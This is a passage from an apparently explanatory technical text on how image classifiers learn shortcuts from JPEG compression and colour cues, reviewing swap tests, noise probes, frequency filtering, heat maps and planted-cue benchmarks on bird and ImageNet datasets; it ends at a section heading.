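A network can have a high flip rate without using a shortcut. A second, hypothetical network learned from pictures with no link between grayscale and species. It uses fur colour as ordinary evidence, so its accuracy drops from 95 to 80 per cent on both animals when the pictures turn grey, and at least 15 per cent of its answers flip. But its accuracy averages 87.5 per cent both on the pictures we called aligned, colour cats and grayscale dogs, and on the others. The gap is zero because the loss affects both classes equally. A tester who tried only cats would see a 15-point drop and might blame a shortcut.

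The loss does not always cancel out like this. If many of the cats are ginger, removing colour destroys more evidence for "cat" than for "dog", and predictions shift towards "dog" whatever the training set looked like. Even an improvement in accuracy on grayscale dogs is not conclusive, because some brown dogs may have looked like ginger cats in colour. Compression tests are less prone to this problem. For example, when compression made FFHQ faces easier for a detector to recognise as real, lost detail was an unlikely explanation.

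The most convincing control is a second network with the same design, trained on the same photographs with the cue assigned at random. If the original network has a gap of 28 points and the control has a gap of 6, about 22 points come from the pairing of cue and label. If the cue is grayscale, this control requires colour originals of the training photographs.

A tester who cannot retrain the network needs to alter the test image in a way that removes the same information without adding the cue. For compression, the tester can blur a lightly compressed picture until it is as sharp as the heavily compressed version. If compression shifts predictions towards the class whose training images were compressed, and blurring does not, lost sharpness is not the main cause. The match is only approximate because blur and compression do not remove exactly the same detail.

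### Noise with a grid, and photographs with the wrong grid

A probe image with no subject can also test whether the cue alone is enough to determine the prediction. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, used such probes on networks that estimate a photograph's rotation angle. Researchers usually make training data for this task by rotating upright photographs by known angles and cropping off the corners. Most stored photographs are JPEGs, so the rotation also tilts their 8 × 8 block grid, which reveals the angle.

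The simplest test was to save the rotated test pictures again as JPEGs at quality 90, which adds a new, upright grid and largely overwrites the tilted one. The table gives average errors for networks that all use the ConvNeXt V2 Base design and were trained on the same photographs, about 83,000 from COCO, but differ in the form of their output.

| Form of output | Error before resaving | Error after resaving |
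|---|---|---|
| Regression, two coordinates on a circle | 4.45° | 4.86° |
| Regression, three phase-shifted waves | 4.88° | 5.14° |
| 360 one-degree bins, exact labels | 3.35° | 19.39° |
| 360 bins, smoothed labels | 4.28° | 19.73° |
| 360 bins, broad bell-shaped labels | 3.13° | 23.45° |

All three networks with bins did better than the two that predicted continuous values before resaving, but far worse afterwards. The other two network designs that Woehrer tried on COCO showed the same pattern, with error rising by at most 1.2° for these two forms of regression and by at least 4.5° for bins. A comparison using only ordinary test pictures would therefore have been misleading, because the binned networks' advantage came from the grid.

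To check whether the networks could use the grid without any content, Woehrer generated 1,000 pictures of random noise with no natural upright direction, saved them as JPEGs, then rotated and cropped them. The grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so it can reveal the angle only up to a multiple of 90°. Allowing for this, a random guess comes within 5° of the correct angle 10/90 = 11.1 per cent of the time. These are the results for a binned network trained on about 117,000 COCO photographs:

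| Compression of the noise before rotation | Predictions within 5° |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| Quality 90 | 42.1% |
| Quality 75 | 78.1% |
| Quality 50 | 96.1% |

The noise contains nothing to recognise, and the predictions became more accurate as the grid became stronger. Resaving photographs once raised this network's average error on them from 2.84° to 24.45°. About three quarters of its predictions were then within 2° of a multiple of 90°, as expected if it was using the new upright grid.

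The conflict probe uses images in which the content and the cue point to different answers. Woehrer blurred 300 test photographs to suppress their original grids, then stamped a new grid on each, rotated 20° from the content. Ignoring quarter turns, the predictions of two binned networks were closer to the grid's angle than to the content's in 97 per cent of cases. But the networks still chose the correct quarter turn about 90 per cent of the time. They used the content to estimate the rough orientation and the grid to refine it. A network can therefore recognise its subject and still depend on a shortcut for part of its answer.

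A further control ruled out lost detail as the explanation. Woehrer made two versions of the photographs, one blurred and then rotated, the other blurred, saved as JPEG at quality 95 and then rotated. Both had the same detail, but only the second had a tilted JPEG grid. The two binned networks tested predicted the angle to within 2° more often on the second version, by 23 and 29 percentage points. For networks trained on pictures saved as JPEG once more after rotation, the difference was between −1.3 and +0.6 points.

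Woehrer suggests that the networks with binned outputs learned the cue because their loss falls when an estimate improves by even a fraction of a degree, whereas regression losses hardly change at that scale. This is plausible, but the regression networks also had extra layers before their output, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the one-degree bins. The amount of training data also mattered. With only 1,474 training photographs, which also had JPEG grids, no network collapsed after resaving, although some binned networks lost a little precision. A cue that a network barely uses in a small pilot study may therefore become important in the full training run.

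The same probes would work for a face classifier such as the smile network. A tester could save a thousand noise pictures at quality 95 and again at quality 50, then compare how many the network labels "smiling". If the share rises from 20 to 90 per cent, compression alone can determine the label. Finding no change would be weaker evidence, because the network might use compression only when a face is present. Noise can also produce odd responses because it is unlike anything in the training set. Two of the 18 COCO networks that Woehrer trained with the extra save exceeded the limit on the noise probe but passed the controls on photographs, and Woehrer could not identify what they were responding to.

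### Traces in a frozen encoder

Many developers train only a small classifier on the output of an existing encoder, a network already trained to turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. The encoder is frozen, so its internal numbers do not change during this training. If the features carry compression traces, any classifier built on them can use compression as a shortcut when compression is correlated with the label in the new training data.

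Metadata prediction measures whether a model's features contain traces of image processing. Each new picture is processed with a randomly chosen setting, and the measure is how accurately a linear classifier can identify that setting from the picture's features. Because the setting is random, the picture's subject gives no clue to it. The same test can help an auditor identify compression settings. Besides the six JPEG settings, Ramos and colleagues used three strengths of sharpening, three amounts of resizing and four methods of interpolation (the rule that fills in pixel values during resizing). Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time for sharpening and for resizing, and 25 per cent for interpolation.

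The 47 encoders tested on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs sorted by species, belonged to three families. Supervised encoders learned from class labels, self-supervised ones from pictures without labels, and image-text encoders such as CLIP from pictures with captions. On ImageNet, JPEG, sharpening and resizing settings could be recovered from image-text encoders with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Many supervised encoders, mostly built on ConvNeXt, also did well. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst, and interpolation was the hardest setting to recover for every family.

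Ramos and colleagues attribute the low scores of self-supervised encoders to training that heavily alters the colours, blur and framing of images. That cannot be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, an image-text encoder trained without such heavy changes, also encodes less about JPEG compression than others in its family.

A classifier may not use image metadata even when its features predict that metadata accurately. Stojnić and colleagues measured this prediction accuracy at successive stages of three versions of the same network. In all three, features from the second of five stages already predicted the processing settings well. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, accuracy then fell in the later stages, which produce the features used for the final answer. It kept rising in a network trained on images whose compression was strongly linked to their class. A tester who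 took features from an early stage would find compression traces in both networks and miss this difference.

#### When traces compete with the subject

Semantic prediction distraction measures how much the traces interfere with recognising the subject. It uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training pictures whose features are most similar to the test picture's and takes their most common label. Ramos and colleagues compared two arrangements in which the training pictures are processed differently for each test picture.

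In the first arrangement, pos-same, training pictures of the correct class have the same compression as the test picture and those of every other class have a different one. In the second, neg-same, the other classes have the same compression as the test picture and the correct class does not. Stojnić and colleagues define the distraction as

Δ = |A_pos-same − A_neg-same|

where A is the accuracy in each arrangement. If an encoder reaches 82 per cent in the first and 70 per cent in the second, the distraction is 12 points. An encoder whose features contained no compression traces would score the same in both.

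An example with one test picture of a cat shows why this works. Suppose its features have a similarity of 0.60 to those of the most similar cat in the training set and 0.55 to those of the most similar dog, and that matching compression adds 0.08.

| Training pictures with the same compression as the test picture | Nearest cat | Nearest dog | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0.63 | Cat |
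| None | 0.60 | 0.55 | Cat |
| Only cats (pos-same) | 0.68 | 0.55 | Cat |
| Only dogs (neg-same) | 0.60 | 0.63 | Dog |

The second row is the control for ordinary damage. As in a conventional robustness test, the test pictures differ from all the training pictures, and the prediction does not change because similarity to both animals falls equally. Ramos and colleagues found this pattern in real encoders. Accuracy was usually only slightly below the baseline when no training picture matched, but it changed considerably for some encoders when the match depended on class. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly had little effect. Image-text encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least.

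The two measures can differ widely for the same encoder. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion for the ImageNet classes, all compressed with the same high-quality settings. Metadata prediction was 29.9 per cent for JPEG and 61.6 per cent for resizing, but the distraction was only 2.0 and 6.1 points. Training on real ImageNet pictures gave similar values. Compressing the generated training set uniformly therefore did not stop the networks from encoding traces of image processing. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator had reproduced traces from its own training pictures.

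Ramos and colleagues avoided artificial processing by photographing 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, from the same angle and without flash. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner in a collection of other pictures. All the encoders did worse when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the query than when they came from the other type, because the wrong pictures then matched the query's camera type and the correct partner did not. One encoder's success rate dropped from nearly 100 per cent to below 85 per cent, and the image-text family again showed the largest differences.

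This test shows that the effect occurs without anyone manipulating files, but it cannot separate compression from the lens, the sensor or the phone's automatic sharpening. The pos-same and neg-same arrangements isolate one setting, but few real datasets link a setting to class so completely. The nearest-neighbour method also uses the features as they are, whereas a trained classifier can learn to give less weight to the ones that carry compression. An encoder with a high distraction score is a riskier choice for a dataset with unequal compression, but only a swap test on the finished classifier can show whether that classifier uses compression as a cue.

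### Keeping only some frequencies

A tester can run a frequency test without first suspecting a particular cue. The Fourier transform rewrites a whole picture as a sum of waves, much as JPEG's cosine transform does for each block. The tester removes some of the waves, rebuilds the picture and checks whether the network still gives the same label.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, removed frequencies one at a time from the test pictures of each class and ranked the frequencies by how much removing each one increased the loss. They then filtered every test picture to keep only the top 5 per cent of frequencies for a given class. If the network still recognises a high share of pictures from that class and also assigns a high share of pictures from other classes to it, a small set of frequencies is enough to produce the label whatever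 the picture shows.

The Siamese cat results come from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One ResNet18 network was trained normally and another with stylised pictures, whose textures had been replaced to encourage the use of shape.

| Training | Siamese cats still recognised | Other pictures labelled "Siamese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 4% |
| Stylised pictures | 98% | 55% |

After the stylised training, the network labelled more than half of the filtered pictures of other things as Siamese cats. On unfiltered pictures, the same network recognised 96 per cent of the cats and mislabelled only 1 per cent of the other pictures, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Wang and colleagues describe the shortcut as based on shape. It is unrelated to compression and arose in training meant to reduce reliance on texture.

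Fur and compression both affect fine detail, so frequency alone does not identify the cue. The spacing of the compression block grid is a more specific sign. In an unresized picture 224 pixels across, a grid with a period of 8 pixels repeats 28 times, so its trace should be strongest at 28, 56 and 84 cycles across the picture. A network that depends on those frequencies but not on neighbouring ones may be using the grid. If originals of various sizes were resized to 224 pixels, their grids repeat at different rates, and a map for the whole class may miss them.

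Colour is harder to find by filtering frequencies. An even colour cast appears in the average of each colour channel, which is the channel's zero-frequency component. Wang and colleagues' filter treats all three channels alike, so keeping or removing this component also keeps or removes overall brightness. To test for a cast, one would have to filter the colour values separately from the luma, or swap the colour.

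Removing one frequency at a time can also miss groups that matter only together, and it takes too long for large collections. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) instead tests random groups of frequencies and narrows the search in stages. Searching all 1,000 ImageNet classes took 220 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 8,500 for the earlier method. The search found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. But the paper counts a class as affected if the network still recognises enough of that class's filtered pictures, whether or not it mislabels others. The ordinary network's Siamese cats, at 80 and 4 per cent, would count at a threshold of one half, even though those frequencies seem quite specific to the cats.

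Retraining a network without certain frequencies helps to show whether it depends on the wrong ones. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks that depend on texture, including telling real pictures from generated ones. Their networks relied mostly on a few low frequencies, which they associate with shading and camera effects. When the researchers removed these frequencies from both training and test pictures and retrained the networks, accuracy improved, in some tasks by up to 10 per cent, so the higher frequencies held better evidence. Retraining let the networks adapt to the change, which altering only the test pictures would not. The result also means that a shortcut based on image processing need not be in the finest detail, where one would first look for compression.

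### What a heat map can and cannot locate

Explanation methods are meant to reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. The most familiar is the heat map, which marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to the network's answer. Heat maps work well when the cue is in a particular part of the picture. For the leopard pictures, they showed that most of the evidence came from the dark border, a narrow strip that contained no leopard.

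A cue spread evenly across a picture does not stand out on a heat map. Each of the 784 JPEG blocks in a 224 × 224 pixel picture would supply about 0.13 per cent of the evidence. If a face fills 70 per cent of the crop, about the same share of the evidence would fall on it, and a viewer might conclude that the network was relying on facial features. Real compression traces are uneven because compression affects smooth skin and sharp edges differently, but this can make the map more misleading by concentrating the evidence around the eyes or mouth. The map shows where the evidence is, so it cannot distinguish a smile from a saturation cue in the same pixels.

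Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, give an example using CelebA faces whose labels were linked to gender. Heat maps for an ordinary convolutional classifier highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, all reasonable places to look on a face, and none made the link with gender obvious. The maps did help with photographs of lemons, where they highlighted brown patches for bad lemons but the background for good ones, because the good lemons had been photographed from further away.

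#### Would an autoencoder do better?

Müller and colleagues propose searching for cues with a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces each picture to a few numbers (10 or 32 in their experiments) and then rebuilds the picture from them. Each number tends to control one property, such as colour or position. They compare each number's distribution between classes using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one class's values would have to move to match the other's. They then vary the numbers that differ most and look at how the rebuilt picture changes. A person has to decide whether the property belongs to the subject or is a shortcut.

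In Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colours are deliberately linked to their labels, the number that controlled colour ranked first out of 32. The method also found the backgrounds in a dataset of bird pictures, the distance to the lemons in another, and the position of patients in chest X-rays. Checking the three highest-ranked numbers was enough to find the shortcut in all six datasets tested, including one of sound recordings.

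This makes the method promising for strong colour casts, though coloured digits are a much easier case than a small difference in saturation between two sets of animal photographs. None of the six collections tested a compression cue, and there are reasons to expect the method to miss one. A colour picture of 128 × 128 pixels, the size Müller and colleagues used, has 49,152 values, which the autoencoder must summarise in at most 32 numbers. Leaving out a colour cast would make the rebuilt picture visibly wrong because the cast changes nearly all of those values, but light compression changes most of them by only a few grey levels, so the autoencoder can leave out its traces with little error. Shrinking the pictures to 128 pixels weakens these traces further.

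The autoencoder also learns only from the dataset, not from the classifier under test. If colour is among its highest-ranked numbers, then colour differs between the classes, as a histogram of saturation would also show, but the classifier may still ignore colour.

#### Generated counterfactuals

A counterfactual method uses a generative model to edit a picture until the classifier's predicted label changes, then compares the picture before and after. If the label changes from "cat" to "dog" when the generator drains the colour from the whole picture but leaves the animal otherwise unchanged, the classifier is probably using colour as a shortcut. The tester doesn't need to suspect a colour shortcut beforehand to find it this way.

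For compression, the generator would have to produce realistic block grids and coefficient gaps. A person would be unlikely to notice the edit, so measuring sharpness, saturation and grid strength before and after each edit would be more reliable than looking. If the generator was trained on the same biased collection, and most smiling faces in it are heavily compressed, an edit that adds a smile may add compression too. A changed label would then not show which of the two the classifier had used. The tester would have to apply each change separately, which for compression means saving the original photograph at two quality factors and running the swap test.

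## Planting a compression cue: birds and ImageNet classes

If a swap test finds no effect, the network may be ignoring the cue, or the test may be too weak to detect its use. Ordinary datasets cannot show which is true, because nobody knows for certain what the network learned from them. Researchers therefore plant a cue by processing the pictures so that some property predicts the label to a known degree. A test that misses a planted shortcut will probably miss a natural one too, and a successful remedy should make the network behave like one trained without the cue.

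Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, recommend this kind of dry run for any explanation method. They took photographs of easily confused bird species and shuffled the labels so that the species no longer predicted them. They then chose one label and altered part of every picture that had it, for example by blurring that part or adding a watermark. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, which they could only do by using the alteration. None of the five heat-map methods reliably located it. On average, the best method put 69 per cent of the evidence in altered regions that covered 40 per cent of the picture.

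Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels because a network can ignore a planted cue. In an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, the background matched the label perfectly, but they found that a network trained on it could score well from the animal alone. A heat map that highlighted the animal was therefore not necessarily wrong. Shuffling prevents a network from scoring well without the cue. With two classes, each label is kept with probability r and flipped otherwise, and the cue is planted according to the new labels. A network that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. At r = 0.8, its chance of getting 190 of 200 test pictures right is less than one in a hundred million.

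Because the new labels no longer describe the pictures, this method can check an explanation tool but cannot show whether a network would rely on compression over a real smile. To test that, the researcher has to keep the original labels and confirm after training that the network uses the cue.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, do this with a one-way version of the flip rate. They take pictures that lack the cue and that the network does not assign to the cue's class, add the cue, and measure the fraction that the network now assigns to that class. If heavy compression turns 180 of 200 "neutral" answers into "smiling", the score is 0.90. They count a network as relying on the cue if it scores above 0.85 and as normal if it scores below 0.1.

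### Preparing the pictures

The researcher needs a cue that software can set, such as the quality factor, and a label that a network can learn without that cue. The original pictures should be lossless or lightly compressed. Each picture then gets the usual setting for its class with a probability equal to the chosen alignment rate.

If a researcher resaves one class of pictures at JPEG quality 50, the "clean" class also needs one extra save, for example at quality 95, because saving alone may make pictures harder for a network to classify. This seems to have happened with ImageNet-C, a widely used set of test pictures with added noise, blur and other damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that the published JPEG files are significantly harder for networks than the same damage applied in memory, apparently because saving them added compression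 traces. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the two versions as separate tests for this reason.

Resizing and compression also have to happen in the same order throughout. Compressing the pictures before shrinking them imitates a dataset built from a website that compresses uploads. Shrinking them first leaves the block grid intact, which makes the cue cleaner and easier to learn, so it may exaggerate the danger.

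The same test photographs should then appear in three versions. For the smile example, with heavy compression planted in the smiling faces, these would be:

| Test set | Smiling faces | Neutral faces |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Quality 50 | Quality 95 |
| Conflicting | Quality 95 | Quality 50 |
| Unprocessed | Original | Original |

The unprocessed set shows how well the network would classify ordinary pictures, but its compression still favours one label. Originals at quality 98 look much more like images at quality 95 than at quality 50, so a network that relies on compression would label most of them "neutral". A control network, trained with the settings assigned at random, shows how much the compression itself reduces accuracy.

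### From alignment rate to Cramér's V

Suppose a set of pictures has two equal classes, a cue with two values, and an alignment rate a of at least one half in both classes. A program that predicts the label from the cue alone is right on exactly the aligned pictures, so its accuracy is a.

For Cramér's V, the cross-table has two aligned cells with an/2 pictures each and two conflicting cells with (1 − a)n/2. If cue and label were unrelated, each cell would hold n/4. Every cell therefore differs from its expected count by n(2a − 1)/4, which gives

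χ² = 4 · [n(2a − 1)/4]² / (n/4) = n(2a − 1)²

V = √(χ²/n) = 2a − 1

| Alignment rate | Cue-only accuracy | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

With many classes, researchers often assign one of m settings to each class. A picture gets its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise gets one drawn at random from all m, which may be the same one. The alignment rate is then p + (1 − p)/m. If each setting belongs to the same number of classes, the same calculation gives V = p for any m.

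V and cue-only accuracy can differ greatly in such designs. If 200 species share two settings and p = 1, V is 1 because the species determines the setting exactly. But the setting only narrows the answer to 100 species, so a program given only the setting is right 1 per cent of the time. The cue is still useful to a network that also uses the bird's appearance.

### When a planted benchmark is invalid

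A strong association does not guarantee a useful benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared eight datasets that researchers use to rank methods for countering shortcuts, and found that the rankings often disagreed. The best of 22 methods on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, was the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects, plants and animals in different surroundings.

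Bell and colleagues argue that a valid benchmark must make ordinary training fail on some groups of pictures, each defined by a label and a cue. It must also give different methods different scores, and rank them much as other benchmarks of similar difficulty do. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, met none of these conditions. After ordinary training, the standard deviation of accuracy across groups was only 0.65 points, which left little failure for a remedy to correct. But the pictures in the version they used had no background labels, so the groups were simply the classes, which may have hidden a real problem.

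To measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the shortcut, they train one network normally and another with extra weight on rare groups, then compare them on the group with the lowest accuracy:

K = log [P(labels | pictures, reweighted network) / P(labels | pictures, ordinary network)]

K is near zero if reweighting makes no difference, and high if the ordinary network does badly because of the shortcut. For Waterbirds it was 1.32. Bell and colleagues built a dataset of animal and plant pictures from Asia and Europe, with the same number of pictures in each group as Waterbirds. The association was therefore equally strong, but K was only 0.22. A simple classifier could not use a pretrained network's features to tell the continents apart, so the continent was of little use as a shortcut.

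The same can happen with compression if the training software removes the traces by shrinking or blurring the pictures. A researcher can check this beforehand by training a small classifier to predict the compression setting from the pictures as the network will receive them. K also depends on how hard the real task is. It rose when Bell and colleagues added noise to the birds, because the background became relatively more useful.

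K also requires some conflicting pictures in the training set. At an alignment rate of 95 per cent, the smile dataset has 25 pictures in each conflicting group, and each of these pictures gets a weight of 1,000/25 = 40, compared with 1,000/475 = 2.1 for an aligned one. At 100 per cent, there are no conflicting pictures to reweight. Researchers can use a fully aligned dataset to check whether a test detects a shortcut, but not to fairly compare remedies that depend on conflicting pictures.

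Bell and colleagues suggest finding the valid benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own dataset, then choosing the method that performs best on it. In five of eight trials, this picked the best of three candidate methods or tied for best, but the margin was never much more than a point. For faces, they advise against using the popular CelebA benchmark, because it depends on annotators' binary judgements of gender.

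### Compressing half the bird species

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) planted a compression cue in CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They compressed all the pictures of 100 randomly chosen species at quality 20 and left those of the other 100 unchanged. They then trained three versions of ProtoPNet, a network designed to explain its answers, each with a different backbone, the part that turns a picture into features.

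In the table, "half compressed" means test pictures processed like the training pictures, with the same 100 species compressed at quality 20. The last two columns are for networks trained with compression applied at random.

| Backbone | Normal training, original test | Planted cue, half compressed | Planted cue, original test | Random compression, half compressed | Random compression, original test |
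|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75% | 80.19% | 44.75% | 74.70% | 76.32% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58% | 82.14% | 46.12% | 76.58% | 77.70% |
| VGG-19 | 76.39% | 81.08% | 49.60% | 74.59% | 76.30% |

With the ResNet-18 backbone, the planted cue raised accuracy from 75.75 to 80.19 per cent, even though half the pictures had lost detail. The cue helps because it halves the number of candidate species. If two sparrows look alike, the chance that only one of them belongs to the compressed half is about even, and in that case the network can use compression to tell them apart. If every mistake were a choice between two species, this would remove half the mistakes and raise accuracy to about 88 per cent. The actual gain was much smaller, perhaps because heavy compression made the birds harder to recognise or because the network learned less about them.

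On the original test pictures, accuracy fell by 35.4 points to 44.75 per cent. The pictures of the 100 uncompressed species are identical in both test sets, so the network's answers for them cannot have changed, and the whole drop comes from the other half. If both halves have about the same number of test pictures, accuracy on the compressed species fell by about 71 points when their pictures were shown uncompressed. If the network had been equally accurate on both halves before, it would now recognise only about 9 per cent of these birds.

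The uncompressed pictures contain more detail, so lost information cannot explain the drop. Hoffmann and colleagues trained only one network per backbone and selected the version with the highest test accuracy, so differences of a point or two mean little. But the drop was more than 30 points with all three backbones, which is far too large for either of those choices to explain.

The experiment lacks a fully conflicting test set, which would also compress images of the species that the network had only seen without added compression. Because images of those species were left unprocessed, the network could have used the presence of an extra round of compression as a cue, as well as its strength. At quality 20, the strength alone is probably enough to tell the two groups apart.

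#### Why the prototypes hid the cause

ProtoPNet classifies a picture by comparing its parts with prototypes, which are patches of training pictures. There are ten for each species. For a patch whose features lie at distance d from a prototype, the similarity score is

s = log[(d + 1)/(d + ε)]

where ε is a small constant. If ε is negligible, a distance of 0.02 gives a score of 3.9 and a distance of 0.5 gives 1.1. The network displays the best-matching prototypes next to the matching parts of the test picture, so a user might see that it recognised a bird by its wing.

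Hoffmann and colleagues took compressed test pictures that the network classified correctly, noted the highest-scoring prototype for each, and repeated the comparison with the uncompressed versions. In their examples, that prototype's score dropped sharply, although the two versions look nearly the same to a person. The order of the prototypes changed too, so removing the compression did not lower all the scores equally.

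The display shows which patches match but not what they have in common, so it hid the cause. When a species' training pictures are compressed, all its prototypes come from compressed pictures. A user sees two wings side by side and concludes that the network compared their shape or markings, when much of the similarity may come from compression.

Other kinds of explanation have a similar weakness. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. The participants were given heat maps, influential training pictures or a method that measures the effect of a named concept. None of these helped people who had not been told about a possible shortcut. Only the concept method helped those who had been told, and only when the cue was visible.

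#### Random compression during training

To remedy this, Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training picture a 50 per cent chance of compression at quality 20, whatever its species. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 74.70 per cent on the half-compressed test set and 76.32 per cent on the original one. Compression had previously raised accuracy on the affected species by 71 points, but now lowered it by about 3, as one would expect from lost detail. The similarity scores also became more stable, though some erratic changes remained.

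Hoffmann and colleagues appear to have applied the random compression to the original photographs, not to the collection in which half the species were already compressed. Without the originals, random compression would leave half the pictures of the clean species uncompressed in each round of training, while every picture of the other species would stay compressed. The network could still rule out 100 species whenever it saw an uncompressed picture. The experiment therefore shows that a network can cope with compression that is unrelated to species, but not that random compression would remove the bias from a dataset that already has it.

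### Assigning 22 settings to ImageNet classes

Stojnić and colleagues planted a subtler cue in ImageNet-1k. They made 22 compression settings by combining 11 quality factors (the odd numbers from 75 to 95) with two ways of storing colour, 4:2:0 and full resolution. They randomly assigned one setting to each of the 1,000 classes, then recompressed every picture, using its class's setting with probability p and a random one otherwise. They trained a ResNet50 on seven versions of the dataset with different values of p.

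On the original test pictures, a weak link between compression and class made no noticeable difference to class accuracy, but a strong one reduced it significantly. On test pictures compressed by the same rule as the training pictures, accuracy rose with p. This is the same pattern as with the birds, and a developer who tested only on pictures from the same source as the training set would see only an improvement.

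The researchers also applied the two measures from Ramos and colleagues. Metadata prediction measures how well a linear classifier recovers the compression setting from the network's features. It was close to chance at p = 0 and rose with p. Semantic prediction distraction, which measures how much matching or mismatched compression changes class accuracy, also rose with p. For comparison, a ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet scored 37.3 per cent on metadata prediction, against 16.7 for chance, and had a distraction of 2.7 points. Two vision transformers, which have a different architecture from ResNet50, showed the same trends.

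Metadata prediction is lower at p = 0 than in the ordinary network, which Stojnić and colleagues take as confirmation that ImageNet's natural association has an effect. But recompression at p = 0 both breaks that association and trains the network on pictures of every class at many quality levels, which could itself teach it to ignore compression. The natural association (V = 0.047) is also much weaker than most of the planted ones, so the accuracy lost at high p is a poor guide to the harm the natural one does.

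#### Traces that nobody planted

Only the JPEG settings depended on the class, but networks trained with a higher p also carried more information about resizing, camera maker and aperture. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks became sensitive to faint pixel-level traces in general. Planting a resizing cue, with 13 factors from a quarter to four times the original area, also made networks more sensitive to processing and camera traces. So even if a swap test shows that a network responds to resizing, this does not prove that resizing differed between the classes.

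In another version of the experiment, every picture in a fraction of the classes had its class's usual setting, and pictures in the other classes had random ones. This affected the networks more than giving the usual setting to the same fraction of pictures in every class. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that it matters whether whole classes are linked to a setting. A simpler explanation is that the association was stronger. If a fraction f of the classes is perfectly linked, V is √f, so linking 20 per cent of the classes gives a V of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for linking 20 per cent of the pictures in every class.

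Some cues can't be added with software, but a researcher can plant them by choosing which pictures to include. Stojnić and colleagues took a random sample of Re-LAION-2B, in which the association between camera settings and topic had a V of 0.255. They also selected two sets of the same size in which V was 0.166 and 0.396. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily distracted by camera type and the worst at recognising classes. This extends the finding to real camera traces, though selecting pictures by topic and camera may also change the pictures' content.

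#### Where in the network the cue survives

In the earlier layer-by-layer measurements, the network whose metadata prediction kept improving through the later stages was one with a strong planted cue. It diverged from the ordinary network only after the third of five stages. It also retained traces of resizing, which nobody had linked to class. A strong cue therefore seems to affect whether later layers discard the traces, not whether early layers detect them.

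Stojnić and colleagues compressed pictures from two classes at two settings each and plotted the pictures' features in two dimensions. With ordinary training, the pictures grouped mainly by class. With p = 1, they grouped by compression setting instead, and the classes were almost completely mixed.

#### A small benefit for detecting generated images

Sensitivity to processing traces can help a network recognise generated pictures. Stojnić and colleagues used features from these ImageNet networks to label each test picture "real" or "generated" according to its nearest example. With ordinary training, the labels were right 57.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They report that networks trained with p = 0.5 and p = 1 did better, but the gain depended on the generator. For a guided diffusion model, accuracy went from 51.2 per cent with ordinary training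 to 49.9 at p = 0.5 and 55.0 at p = 1. For DALL-E, it barely changed, from 57.4 per cent with ordinary training to 57.5 at p = 1. The result supports a link between sensitivity to processing traces and the ability to detect generated pictures, but accuracy this low would be of little use in practice.

### Cue strength and visibility in the two studies

| | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 200 | 1,000 |
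| Settings | Unprocessed or quality 20 | 22, from quality 75 to 95 |
| Pictures with their class's setting | 100% | 4.5% at p = 0, 100% at p = 1 |
| Classes left once the setting is known | 100 | About 45 at p = 1 |
| Step size for the example coefficient | 60 at quality 20 | 2 to 12 |

At p = 1, the ImageNet cue carries more information than the bird cue. Identifying one of 200 bird species takes the equivalent of 7.6 yes-or-no answers, and the compression cue provides one. Identifying one of 1,000 ImageNet classes takes 10, and the compression setting provides about 4.5 if the network can tell all 22 settings apart.

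That is much harder than spotting quality 20. For the striped pattern used earlier to explain JPEG, the step size is 12 at quality 75 and 11 at quality 77, and resizing makes even that difference harder to detect. The birds' cue has only two values, which are far apart. Hoffmann and colleagues describe its traces as almost unrecognisable to people, but someone who enlarged the pictures might well notice them. Quality 20 removes fine feather detail and can leave visible blocks in smooth areas such as the sky. Few people would see anything wrong with the ImageNet pictures, even at quality 75.

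## Planting a colour cue: grayscale, saturation, hue and brightness

A colour cue survives resizing, which can blur a compression cue, so even very small pictures can carry a colour cue. Two of the main benchmarks with planted colour cues start from CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures, each 32 pixels across. Six of its ten classes are animals (birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses) and four are vehicles.

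### Grayscale in half the classes

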